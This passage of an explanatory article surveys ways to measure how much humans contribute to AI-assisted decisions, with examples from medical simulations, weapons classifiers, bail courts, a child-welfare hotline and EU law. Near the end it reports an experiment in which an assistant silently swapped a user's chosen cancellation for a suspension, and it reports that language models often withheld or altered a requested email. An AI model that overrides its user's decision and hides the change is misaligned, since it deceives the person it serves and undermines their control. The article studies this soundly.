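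The *clinician-specific effect* is the difference in survival probability between versions 3 and 2. In the antibiotics case, it accounts for the whole effect because the clinician's vasopressors save the patient whatever the AI proposes.

An older technique, path-specific effects, blocks some arrows in the causal graph and measures the remaining influence. It uses only two versions of the case and can give wrong results over several rounds. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's proposals and decide when to step in by looking at the patient. The AI's treatment still influences this clinician's later decisions by changing the patient's condition, but one way of blocking the arrows always gives an effect of 0. Unblocking the arrow to the patient's condition fixes this, but can give a positive effect for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

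Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure on a sepsis simulator. The AI chose among eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, and a simulated clinician could override it. Treatment succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or left hospital earlier. The researchers trained the AI on a slightly wrong model that overrated antibiotics and underrated vasopressors, so that the clinician would have reasons to object. A single number set how much the clinician trusted the AI. From 100 failed treatments at each level of trust, they collected 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8.

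Even at a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the apparent benefit of a better proposal therefore came from the clinician's response to it. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician trusted the AI completely. The researchers suggest that the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI, though their study included no real clinicians.

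The score of zero, which is the minimum, depends on how the simulation describes the clinician's action. The simulated clinician either overrides the AI or does nothing, which makes the clinician a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. A fully trusting clinician does nothing in all three versions, so no effect can pass through them. The compliant caseworker at the benefits office also copies the machine, but he is a gate. If we change a recommendation that he copied from refusal to approval, he signs an approval, and his signature would get the claimant the money even with the original recommendation in place. The whole effect passes through him, so he scores the maximum.

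### Splitting the whole effect

In their next paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) account for the rest of the effect. They describe a simulated treatment that failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10. They estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had ordered vasopressors instead of ventilation. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to the later reactions of the AI and the clinician, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

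The researchers then divide the agents' part with the Shapley value, because the separate effects of the AI and the clinician don't add up to their joint effect. In a test on 600 failed treatments, the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. In the step-10 example, the AI's reactions get the larger share. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted how the AI would respond should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

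The formula counts an effect as the patient's part if it needs both the patient's better condition and the agents' reactions, and the 54.4% may include effects of this sort. In the two-step treatment, an override in round 1 would have saved the patient, so its total effect is 1. To find the agents' part, the formula keeps the original first treatment and lets the AI and the clinician act in round 2 as they would have after an override. The patient gets ventilation and then vasopressors, and dies, so the agents' part is 0 and the formula assigns the entire effect to her condition. Yet she would also have died after an override if the AI had not switched treatments in response.

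### What the calculation requires

All these methods need a causal model of how treatments change the patient and how each agent decides. They also need the random noise at each step, or at least its probable values. Records alone don't supply all of this, so the group's later papers assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. That assumption would fail if, for example, a clinician noticed something missing from the model that also affected the patient's chances. The papers also assume *noise monotonicity*, meaning that the analyst can rank each variable's values so that higher noise never produces a lower-ranked value of the variable. In a test with six simulated agents, a wrong ranking could seriously distort the results, although the sepsis results held up under five other rankings.

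The clinician's policy may be the hardest part to obtain. Researchers can rerun a simulated clinician as often as they like, but a hospital, like the benefits office, has only a record of what its staff did.

The computation also grows quickly. A full 20-round sepsis treatment contains 40 actions. There are 91,390 ways to choose four of them, and with seven alternatives for each action, there are over 219 million combinations to test. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies that total by about 17.

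*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) describes a search that reduces computation by concentrating on promising changes and discarding sets that contain superfluous actions. In a ten-card version of the game Euchre, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take over 10 billion. For Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. These gaps overstate the gain, because the exhaustive search has to check every possibility, whereas the researchers already knew the answer and could see when their method had reached it. Judged by the same rule, a brute-force search that used their new search tree did much better than the exhaustive figures suggest. Compared with that search, their method needed about a fifth as many steps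 in one game and at least 30% fewer in four others.

Those results also assume the analyst knows the luck in each game. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic had to infer it, over 75% of runs in the three games they report came within 0.25 of the correct degrees of responsibility. Some error would remain even with unlimited computing power, because the record of a game doesn't contain enough information about the luck.

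Adding agents increases the computation too. The exact Shapley calculation in the 2024 decomposition grows exponentially with the number of agents, though sampling can approximate it. Dividing the patient's part among the steps takes work that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Mu and Najib prove that computing their shares needs only a modest amount of memory, but their algorithm still goes through every possible group of agents. Each agent also has to decide again in every alternative version of the case. In another experiment from the 2024 paper, a language model gave instructions to two simpler agents, and running the language model took over 90% of the time needed to simulate one alternative history.

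With a longer chain of agents, even the record of what happened may have gaps. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows one AI agent requesting sensitive data but omits the agent that gave it the task. The paper concludes that tracing who caused an outcome through such chains remains largely an open problem. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes building the causal model from certified messages between agents, with a variable for each required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt. It then applies Chockler and Halpern's degrees and labels as a *conduit* anyone who merely passes on what they received. But this label might not distinguish a clinician who copied the AI's proposal from one who independently agreed with it.

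## A weapon operator with a target classifier: an information-theoretic share

The designer of a weapon system wants to know in advance how much its operator will contribute to decisions to fire. Douer and Meyer argue that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility has limited value here, because it applies to one known set of actions and one known outcome and doesn't account for chance. The designer needs an average over future cases that depend partly on chance. They add that an operator and a machine usually rely partly on each other's work, and are rarely full substitutes, as voters on the same side are, or full complements, as officials who must all sign are.

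Their alternative, the responsibility quantification (ResQu) model, measures the operator's contribution by how unpredictable the outcome would be to an observer who knew everything the machine measured and concluded. If that observer could always predict the outcome, the operator contributed nothing.

### Entropy and the responsibility share

*Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an outcome Z it is

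H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the unit is the bit. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit, and if one of the two happens only a fifth of the time, the entropy is 0.722 bits.

*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once we know another variable Y. We calculate the entropy separately for each value of Y and weight the results by how often each value occurs:

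H(Z|Y) = Σ p(y) H(Z | Y = y).

Douer and Meyer define the person's *responsibility share* as

H(Z | automation) / H(Z).

"Automation" here covers all the variables that describe what the machine measures, how it analyses the measurements and which action it selects. The share is 1 if the outcome is statistically independent of these variables and 0 if they completely determine it. When the machine only labels each case and a person then decides, Douer and Meyer simplify the ratio to H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Y is the label.

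This simplified ratio equals 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly two variables are associated. It therefore needs only what Pearl calls "seeing", and an analyst can calculate it from ordinary records. Douer and Meyer assume that the system contains no other source of noise, so they can interpret any uncertainty that the machine's variables leave unexplained as the person's contribution.

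### Engage or abort

The main example is a weapon that finds objects, classifies each as a target or as "noise" (something that resembles a target but that nobody should attack), and shows the label to an operator. The operator also has independent information, such as an optical image when the classifier uses the object's electromagnetic signature. The operator then engages or aborts, and may engage an object that the classifier labelled as noise.

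Douer and Meyer describe both the operator and the classifier with signal detection theory. Each observes a quantity that tends to be higher for targets than for noise. The values for targets and for noise form two overlapping bell curves, so some mistakes are unavoidable. *Detection sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the observer can't tell targets from noise.

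The *response criterion*, β, sets how strong the evidence must be. An observer with a β of 2 calls an object a target only if the observed value is at least twice as likely to come from a target as from noise. The best criterion is

β = (1 − P)/P × (V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN),

where P is the frequency of targets. The second fraction compares what is at stake in the two kinds of case. Its top line is the value of leaving noise alone minus the (negative) value of attacking it, and its bottom line is the value of engaging a target minus the value of missing one. Douer and Meyer set P to 0.2 and the second fraction to 2/3, so β is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7.

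A rational operator who sees the label updates the probability of a target and therefore uses two criteria, a lenient one after the label "target" and a strict one after "noise". Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 2 and the operator's is 1. Out of 1,000 objects, the classifier labels about 193 as targets, and the operator aborts 15 of those engagements. The operator also engages 7 of the 807 objects labeled as noise. H(Z) is then 0.691 bits and H(Z|Y) is 0.135 bits, so the operator's share is just under 0.2, although no weapon fires without the operator's consent.

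Douer and Meyer prove that when the operator and the classifier weigh errors in the same way, the operator's share falls as the classifier becomes more sensitive and rises as the operator does. A better classifier pushes the probability of a target closer to 0 or 1 after each label, so contrary evidence of a given strength is less likely to change the operator's decision. They also prove that the share approaches 0 as the ratio of the classifier's sensitivity to the operator's grows without limit, and 1 as that ratio shrinks to 0. At a target frequency of 0.2, the share gets close to these limits quickly:

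| Classifier's sensitivity relative to the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | Almost 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than 2 | Below 0.2 |
| More than 3 | Very close to 0 |

An operator and a classifier of equal ability don't always each have a 50% share in the decision. When both are poor, the classifier provides little useful information, so the operator relies mostly on their own judgment.

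The share rises again if the operator and the classifier's designers weigh errors differently, for example if the operator regards an attack on civilians as far worse than the designers did. With a classifier three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 0.1 when their criteria are similar. It is between 0.4 and 0.5 when one criterion is more than ten times the other, because the labels no longer match the operator's aims. An organisation could therefore raise its operators' share without improving oversight, by giving them a classifier poorly matched to their priorities.

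Douer and Meyer also find that an operator who must authorise each attack (a gate) and one who can abort it (a switch) can have the same share, since in both designs the operator's choice determines whether the weapon fires. But this calculation doesn't account for the time the operator needs to respond. If an attack develops too fast for that, a weapon that needs authorisation never fires, and one that the operator can only abort always follows the classifier.

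Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, repeat an example from the debate over autonomous weapons. An operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise an attack whenever a light comes on. The operator approves every attack but has no other information to go on, so their share of responsibility is 0. Douer and Meyer therefore consider policies that call for a human in the loop too vague to guide design.

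### Computed, measured and felt responsibility

All these figures describe a perfectly rational operator. To find out how real people compare, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students in Tel Aviv to play a factory's quality inspector. On each trial, the student saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether to accept or reject the item. Rectangles for defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those for intact items. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

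The researchers varied how much the lengths overlapped to give half the students a sensitivity of 1 ("weak" in the table below) and the other half 2.3 ("strong"). Each student worked with a weak machine and a strong one, for 100 trials each, and the first 50 were practice. In a second experiment, 30 weak students worked with two strong machines. One used the criterion that suited the students' payoffs. The other flagged almost every defective item, but also 65% of the intact ones.

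The computed share assumes that students decide rationally, while the measured share is calculated from the decisions they made. The last column gives their average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about how much they felt they had contributed.

| Student | Machine | Computed | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
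| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, suitable criterion | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, flags too much | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation between the computed and measured shares is 0.98, so the model ranks the situations well, but a correlation over six averages can be high even when some predictions are far off. Weak students with a strong and suitable machine had a measured share nearly four times the computed one. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. Their decisions, which combined their own judgment with the machine's, had a sensitivity of about 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better by copying it.

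The students had a fairly accurate sense of how much they contributed. That sense depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually contributed. They also rated the responsibility of another person in the same position about the same as their own.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that most of the participants were engineering students doing a simple task, in which they learned immediately after each trial whether they had been right. The feedback matters for any office that wants to use the results, because an official who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out about the mistake.

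### A dairy where the operator's share was zero

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and after about five minutes the production line starts to turn out green product.

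Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so 99.975% of alerts are true. Operators sometimes remember when they last filled a container, and they estimated that they would judge its state correctly 90% of the time. When an operator believes a container still has milk but the sensor reports that it is empty, the sensor is right 99.8% of the time.

An unnecessary flush costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to look inside a container takes 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels if the alert was true. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing, so a rational operator always flushes. The alert then completely determines the action, and both H(Z|Y) and the operator's share are 0.

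Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the factory: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The operator they interviewed assigned little responsibility for the loss. The supervisor and both managers held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the production worker took a similar view. In the third incident, the operator suspected a false alert, went to check and found the container empty. Most of the five thought this was right, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

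Douer and colleagues conclude that managers may blame operators who were right to trust the machine. They call the five answers anecdotal, though, and the first incident is less clear-cut than the zero makes it seem. The supervisor had filled that container only half an hour earlier, and a full one lasts about four hours. He was out of the room when the alert came, and said later that the operator could have called him. The 99.975% is an average over all alerts, most of which come when a container is due to run out, so it doesn't rule out that someone could have recognised this alert as false.

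### Measures for a single past decision

In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer use the same ratio for a long record of past decisions. Because an average can't settle a dispute about one incident, they also add two measures for a single decision.

The first concerns the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely each state of the world is. A rational person would reach estimate s from the machine's output alone, estimate h from their own observations alone, and estimate a from both. The person's share is

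D(a, s) / [D(a, s) + D(a, h)],

where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. The further the person's own observations move the combined estimate away from the machine's, the larger the share.

In one worked example, a machine with a sensitivity of 2 reports a signal, which alone makes the probability of a signal 72%. The person, whose sensitivity is only 1.5, happens to see evidence that alone would make it 1%. Together they give 8%. The distance from this combined result is 0.58 for the machine alone and 0.16 for the person alone, so the person's share is 0.58/0.74, or about 79%, even though the machine is the better detector.

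The second measure is how reasonable the action was:

e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action),

where U is the expected value of an action given everything the person knew. In the example, rejecting the signal has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it −8.4. The person rejects it and scores the maximum of 1. As it turns out, the signal was real and the rejection was wrong, but a rejection on this evidence will be wrong 8% of the time.

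This second measure depends on the units of the values. Douer and Meyer describe a close call in which the worse of two actions scores 0.78. Multiplying all the values by ten, for example by switching to a smaller currency, would lower that score to 0.09, even though the choice would be the same. Anyone using the formula in an inquiry would have to fix the scale beforehand.

### The share in the benefits office

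In the benefits office, the caseworker refuses 200 of 1,000 claims, so H(Z) is 0.722 bits. Among the 200 claims on which the system recommends refusal, the caseworker approves 5%, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. Among the other 800 the caseworker refuses 1.25%, which leaves 0.097. The weighted average is

H(Z|Y) = 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.135,

and the share is 0.135/0.722 = 0.19.

Both caseworkers get this figure because both produce the same table. The independent caseworker doesn't use the recommendations, yet the formula assigns her less than a fifth of the responsibility. The reverse ratio, which measures how much of the outcome her own view leaves unexplained, is 0, so by the same reasoning the machine contributed nothing of its own. The remaining 0.81 is information that she and the machine have in common, and the ResQu ratio subtracts all of it from her responsibility.

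The full definition, which also accounts for the data the machine collects, can give her an even lower share. If the system reads the same file as she does and she applies the rules consistently, the file fully determines her decision, so her share is 0. This problem doesn't arise in the weapon example because the operator and the classifier observe different things.

Douer and Meyer reply that they set out to measure a *unique* contribution. On their account, people have a significant share only when they supplement or surpass what the machine can do, for instance through an independent source of information. This is a sensible standard for an office that already has the system and wants to know what a caseworker adds. If the office removed either caseworker and issued the recommendations as they stood, the same 20 decisions would change. But switching off the system could change many of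 the compliant caseworker's decisions and none of the independent caseworker's. The share can't reflect that difference, which an office could find only by reversing or withholding some recommendations.

The 2023 measure for a single decision gives people more credit for agreeing with the machine. When the machine's output and the person's own observations imply exactly the same probabilities, the person gets a share of 0.5. The independent caseworker could score 0.5 on a refusal where the file and the recommendation were equally convincing. A caseworker who copied the recommendation without opening the file would score 0, because he had no observations of his own. But one who read the file and ignored it would still score 0.5, because the formula assumes that people rationally use what they have seen.

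A second objection is that the share counts people's mistakes as influence over the outcome. Suppose a third caseworker means to copy every recommendation but presses the wrong button on 20 claims, ten of each kind. The table is the same again, so the share is still 0.19. A caseworker who decided every claim by tossing a coin would score 1, because knowing the recommendation would not help us predict the decision. One who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because we could predict every decision from the recommendation.

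Douer and Meyer's computed share excludes this kind of error by assumption. Their operator is rational and knows how reliable the machine is, so the operator departs from its label only when the evidence justifies it. The general formula doesn't require this assumption, and a share measured from records includes the effects of any mistakes. The weak students in the laboratory, for example, had a large share but made worse decisions than the machine would have made alone. Douer and Meyer describe that share as higher than optimal and offer the computed share as a benchmark. The benefits office could make the same comparison if it knew how accurate its caseworker and its system were. A measured share well above the benchmark would suggest that the caseworker overrules the system too often.

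### When conditions change

The share also depends on *stationarity*, meaning that the probabilities stay the same throughout the period. Suppose all 20 disagreements in the benefits office fell in the first half of the month, and then the caseworker became tired and copied every recommendation. If the system's recommendations were spread evenly, the share would be 0.32 in the first half and 0 in the second. The monthly figure of 0.19 matches neither half, nor their average of 0.16. Douer and Meyer recommend repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilizes, and testing how much it changes when the assumed probabilities change.

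Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, developed a separate model for decisions in which conditions change along the way. They base it on causation strength and derive a person's responsibility from how much the automation influences their decision. In their test case, where a person assigns something to one of two categories, only a highly sensitive machine has much influence, and even that machine is unlikely to move a highly sensitive person from their original position.

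The results are also sensitive to changes in the person's ability. A reviewer who contributes a good deal when fresh may contribute far less when tired, even with the same machine and the same formal authority. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff" and want designers and regulators to take it into account. Their later paper, *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapts an existing model to include how an organisation presents the automation's role to its users. Earlier models left this out, so they would have made the same prediction whether a manager introduced the system to a caseworker as a second opinion or as the normal way to decide. The paper also compares the adapted model with the behaviour of 400 participants in an experiment.

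## Officials who receive machine advice: override counts, experiments and legal tests

The easiest measure for an office to report is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the person's decision differs from the machine's recommendation. In the benefits office it is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, with either caseworker. Only the compliant caseworker is rubber-stamping, so an auditor who took 2% as proof of it would misjudge the independent one.

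A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. Some overrides are mistakes. Suppose, as before, that the system is wrong about 10 of the 200 claims it recommends refusing, and that the caseworker approves 10 of the 200. If these are the same ten claims, the caseworker has prevented every wrongful refusal. The override rate would be the same if the caseworker approved ten others, but the office would then pay ten people who weren't entitled to the money and turn away ten who were.

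Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Their review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Once the office knew which claimants were entitled, it could use their distinction to tell good overrides from bad ones, but it still wouldn't know whether the caseworker had read the other 980 files.

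### The reversal test

The office can tell the two caseworkers apart only by changing the recommendations they see. If it reversed all 1,000 recommendations beforehand, the compliant caseworker would change 980 of his decisions, because he holds to his own view on only 20 claims. The independent caseworker would change none.

The office can't show one caseworker the same claim twice with opposite recommendations, because he would remember it. But it can choose at random which recommendation to display on each claim and then compare the two groups. On average it would find:

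| | Refuses when shown "refuse" | Refuses when shown "approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent caseworker | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Compliant caseworker | 99% | 1% | 98 points |

These percentages belong to the level that Pearl calls "doing". The "seeing" percentages in the monthly records are 95% and 1.25% for both caseworkers. Twenty claims in each group would be plenty to tell the two caseworkers apart, but the office would need far more to detect someone who copies only occasionally.

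A difference of zero shows that the decisions don't depend on the machine, but not that anybody read the files. A caseworker who tossed a coin for every claim would refuse about half of them in both groups, so the difference would also be zero. If a caseworker always did the opposite of what the system recommended, the difference would be −100 points, which would show that his decisions depend on the system.

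The main obstacle is that real people would receive the wrong decisions. To prevent this, the office could hold back the results until a colleague had decided the claims from unaltered files, or use old claims. Caseworkers might also notice absurd recommendations and start reading more carefully. The method is more practical in an AI laboratory, where supervisors can plant flawed proposals and withdraw them in time. Researchers who study officials have mostly withheld the advice at random instead, or looked at cases where the machine gave wrong advice by accident.

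A trial that withholds advice measures what the advice changes compared with no advice, but it can't show how far an official would follow bad advice. A compliant caseworker who receives no recommendation has to read the file. If he then reaches the same conclusions as the system, the trial shows no effect, even though he would have followed a reversed recommendation almost every time.

### A judge who saw the score in half the cases

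In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge soon decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information to produce a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

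In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial of the tool. They believe it was the first such trial in a real criminal court. Court employees calculated the assessment for every case, so the researchers know what the tool recommended even where the judge never saw it. The employees gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't manipulate them.

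Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published counts for 1,891 cases from the trial, which give the following comparison:

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
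| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Without the experiment, a court would have only the right-hand column and would report an override rate of 24.5%. The left-hand column shows that the judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation, so most of the 75.5% agreement in the right-hand column would have occurred anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. This is a net figure, so if seeing the recommendation also led the judge to depart from it in some cases, it changed more than 5.6% of decisions.

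The identical number of signature bonds is a coincidence, but it shows how an average can hide influence. Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions because two shifts cancelled out. The judge required bail more often when the printout recommended bail, and less often when it recommended a signature bond. The researchers also found some evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

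Whether the tool improved the decisions is harder to establish, because nobody knows how the people on whom the judge imposed bail would have behaved after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with a subtraction. The share of cases in which the judge imposed bail needlessly is

P(bail, no misconduct if released) = P(no misconduct if released) − P(released, no misconduct).

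The researchers can observe the last term but not the one before it. Random assignment makes that unobserved term the same in both groups on average, so it cancels when they subtract one group's rate from the other's. They can therefore estimate how much the tool changed the error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. The tool's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble, so a judge who overrode the tool less often would not necessarily have decided better. They present these results as an illustration of their method because the data come from an interim stage of the trial.

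This design may understate the tool's influence, because a judge who sees the printout in half the cases may learn how the tool works and apply that knowledge to the other half. Imai and colleagues assume that the printout in one case didn't affect decisions in another, and they offer some evidence for this. The child-protection trial in *Better Together?* (2025) dealt with part of the problem by randomising households, so staff never saw a score for a family in the control group, however often someone reported the family. But staff could still have learned from the scores they saw for other families.

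### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the screen marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real values, so workers had sometimes seen wrong scores.

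De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The share of reports that workers investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many as it can. But the tool changed which families they investigated. Among reports whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

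The hotline workers did not follow the score blindly, since they treated reports with the same displayed score differently. They investigated 66% of all reports the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with a correct score above the displayed one, and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline workers had noticed real risks.

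The fault altered the machine's output, as in the reversal test, but the affected reports were not a random sample. Families with missing data may differ from others in ways that also affect a worker's decision. We also can't tell from the 57% how much the false "mandatory" label influenced the workers, because we don't know how many of the same families they would have investigated without it. The rise from 58% to 71% gives a rough idea of the tool's influence, but without a control group we can't rule out that other changes contributed.

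De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they had the call itself and the county's correct records, and had learned to decide without a score. New workers who have never done the job unaided might respond differently. The researchers also cite a study of Maryland courts in which human error had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges there tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low in violent cases, and to discount those that were too high. A single figure for how readily an official follows wrong advice would hide this difference.

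Officials' habits can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson (2018) in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits, so a trial in the first months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

### Approving a letter with a different decision in it

The judge and the hotline workers received advice before deciding, but a person using an AI assistant may decide first and leave the assistant to carry out the decision. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what happens when the assistant writes something other than what the person asked for.

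In the experiment, 360 adults in the US managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. Each worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the company to other investors. Later in the story the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

For one group of 60 participants, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Participants could send the letter, ask for revisions or hold it back. The assistant corrected the letter if they said it should cancel the investment, but left the suspension in place if they only asked for a different tone.

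| | Assistant wrote the cancellation | Assistant wrote a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a letter | 53 (88.3%) | 52 (86.7%) |
| Sent the cancellation they had chosen | 53 (88.3%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| Sent the suspension | 0 | 45 (75.0%) |

A log of approvals would look almost the same for both groups. In both, the decision required the participant's signature, which would therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1. But the assistant's draft largely determined what the participant signed. Changing the draft reduced the share of people who cancelled by 77 percentage points. Because Yang assigned the drafts at random, this experiment comes closer to the reversal test than the two field studies do.

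The participants didn't find the altered letter intrusive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57, compared with 2.52 in the group where it had obeyed. In three other groups, the assistant openly objected or asked participants to reconsider. Only 47% to 60% of them sent a letter, and every letter sent was the cancellation. Open resistance therefore stopped more people from acting, but participants still made the decision themselves.

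It isn't clear how many of the 45 people who sent the suspension did so against their will. Afterwards, 34 said they wanted suspension, while 11 still said cancellation. Some of the 34 may have noticed the change and accepted it, and others may have adjusted their account to fit what they had done. Changes of mind were common even among the 60 participants who received the right letter, 26 of whom said at the end that they preferred suspension.

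The assistant followed a script and no real money was at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to an office. But real models do alter decisions in this way. In another part of the study, Yang had six language models discuss a stock-market flotation with a simulated company founder, who decided to keep the company private and asked for an email to the board. Of 90 responses, 9 carried out the decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 contained an email that turned the decision into a delay or a pause. Besides counting approvals and rejections, an office whose system drafts its letters would need to record the official's instruction before the draft appears and compare it with the letter that is sent.

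### What the law asks for

Courts and legislators have described how much a person must contribute to a decision, but none of the provisions discussed here sets a minimum override rate or any other numerical threshold for influence. Anyone who applies them has to choose a measurement that fits the wording.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Baum and Laux note that many people read this as requiring a person to approve the decision before it takes effect. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone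 who routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement.

The reversal test fits that wording better than the override rate does. The right also belongs to each claimant separately. A claimant whose refusal the compliant caseworker copied from the system could therefore argue that the system alone had decided her claim, even though he overrode the system in 20 other cases.

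In its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to automated output that someone else uses to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people's ability to repay. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The national court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

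To establish strong reliance, a regulator would need to know what the official would have done with a different score. Counting how often refusals follow low scores doesn't show this. In the benefits office, that figure is 95% for both caseworkers, although the independent one doesn't use the recommendation at all. The court didn't say how much reliance is enough.

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea in determining which systems face strict regulation. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. Examples are systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

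A trial like the one in Dane County would measure material influence directly, but the Act doesn't specify whether a shift of 5.6 points is material. Timing is also a problem, because the provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, but the system's influence depends on who later uses it. For example, reversing the benefits system's recommendations would change 98% of decisions in one office and none in the other, although both use identical software.

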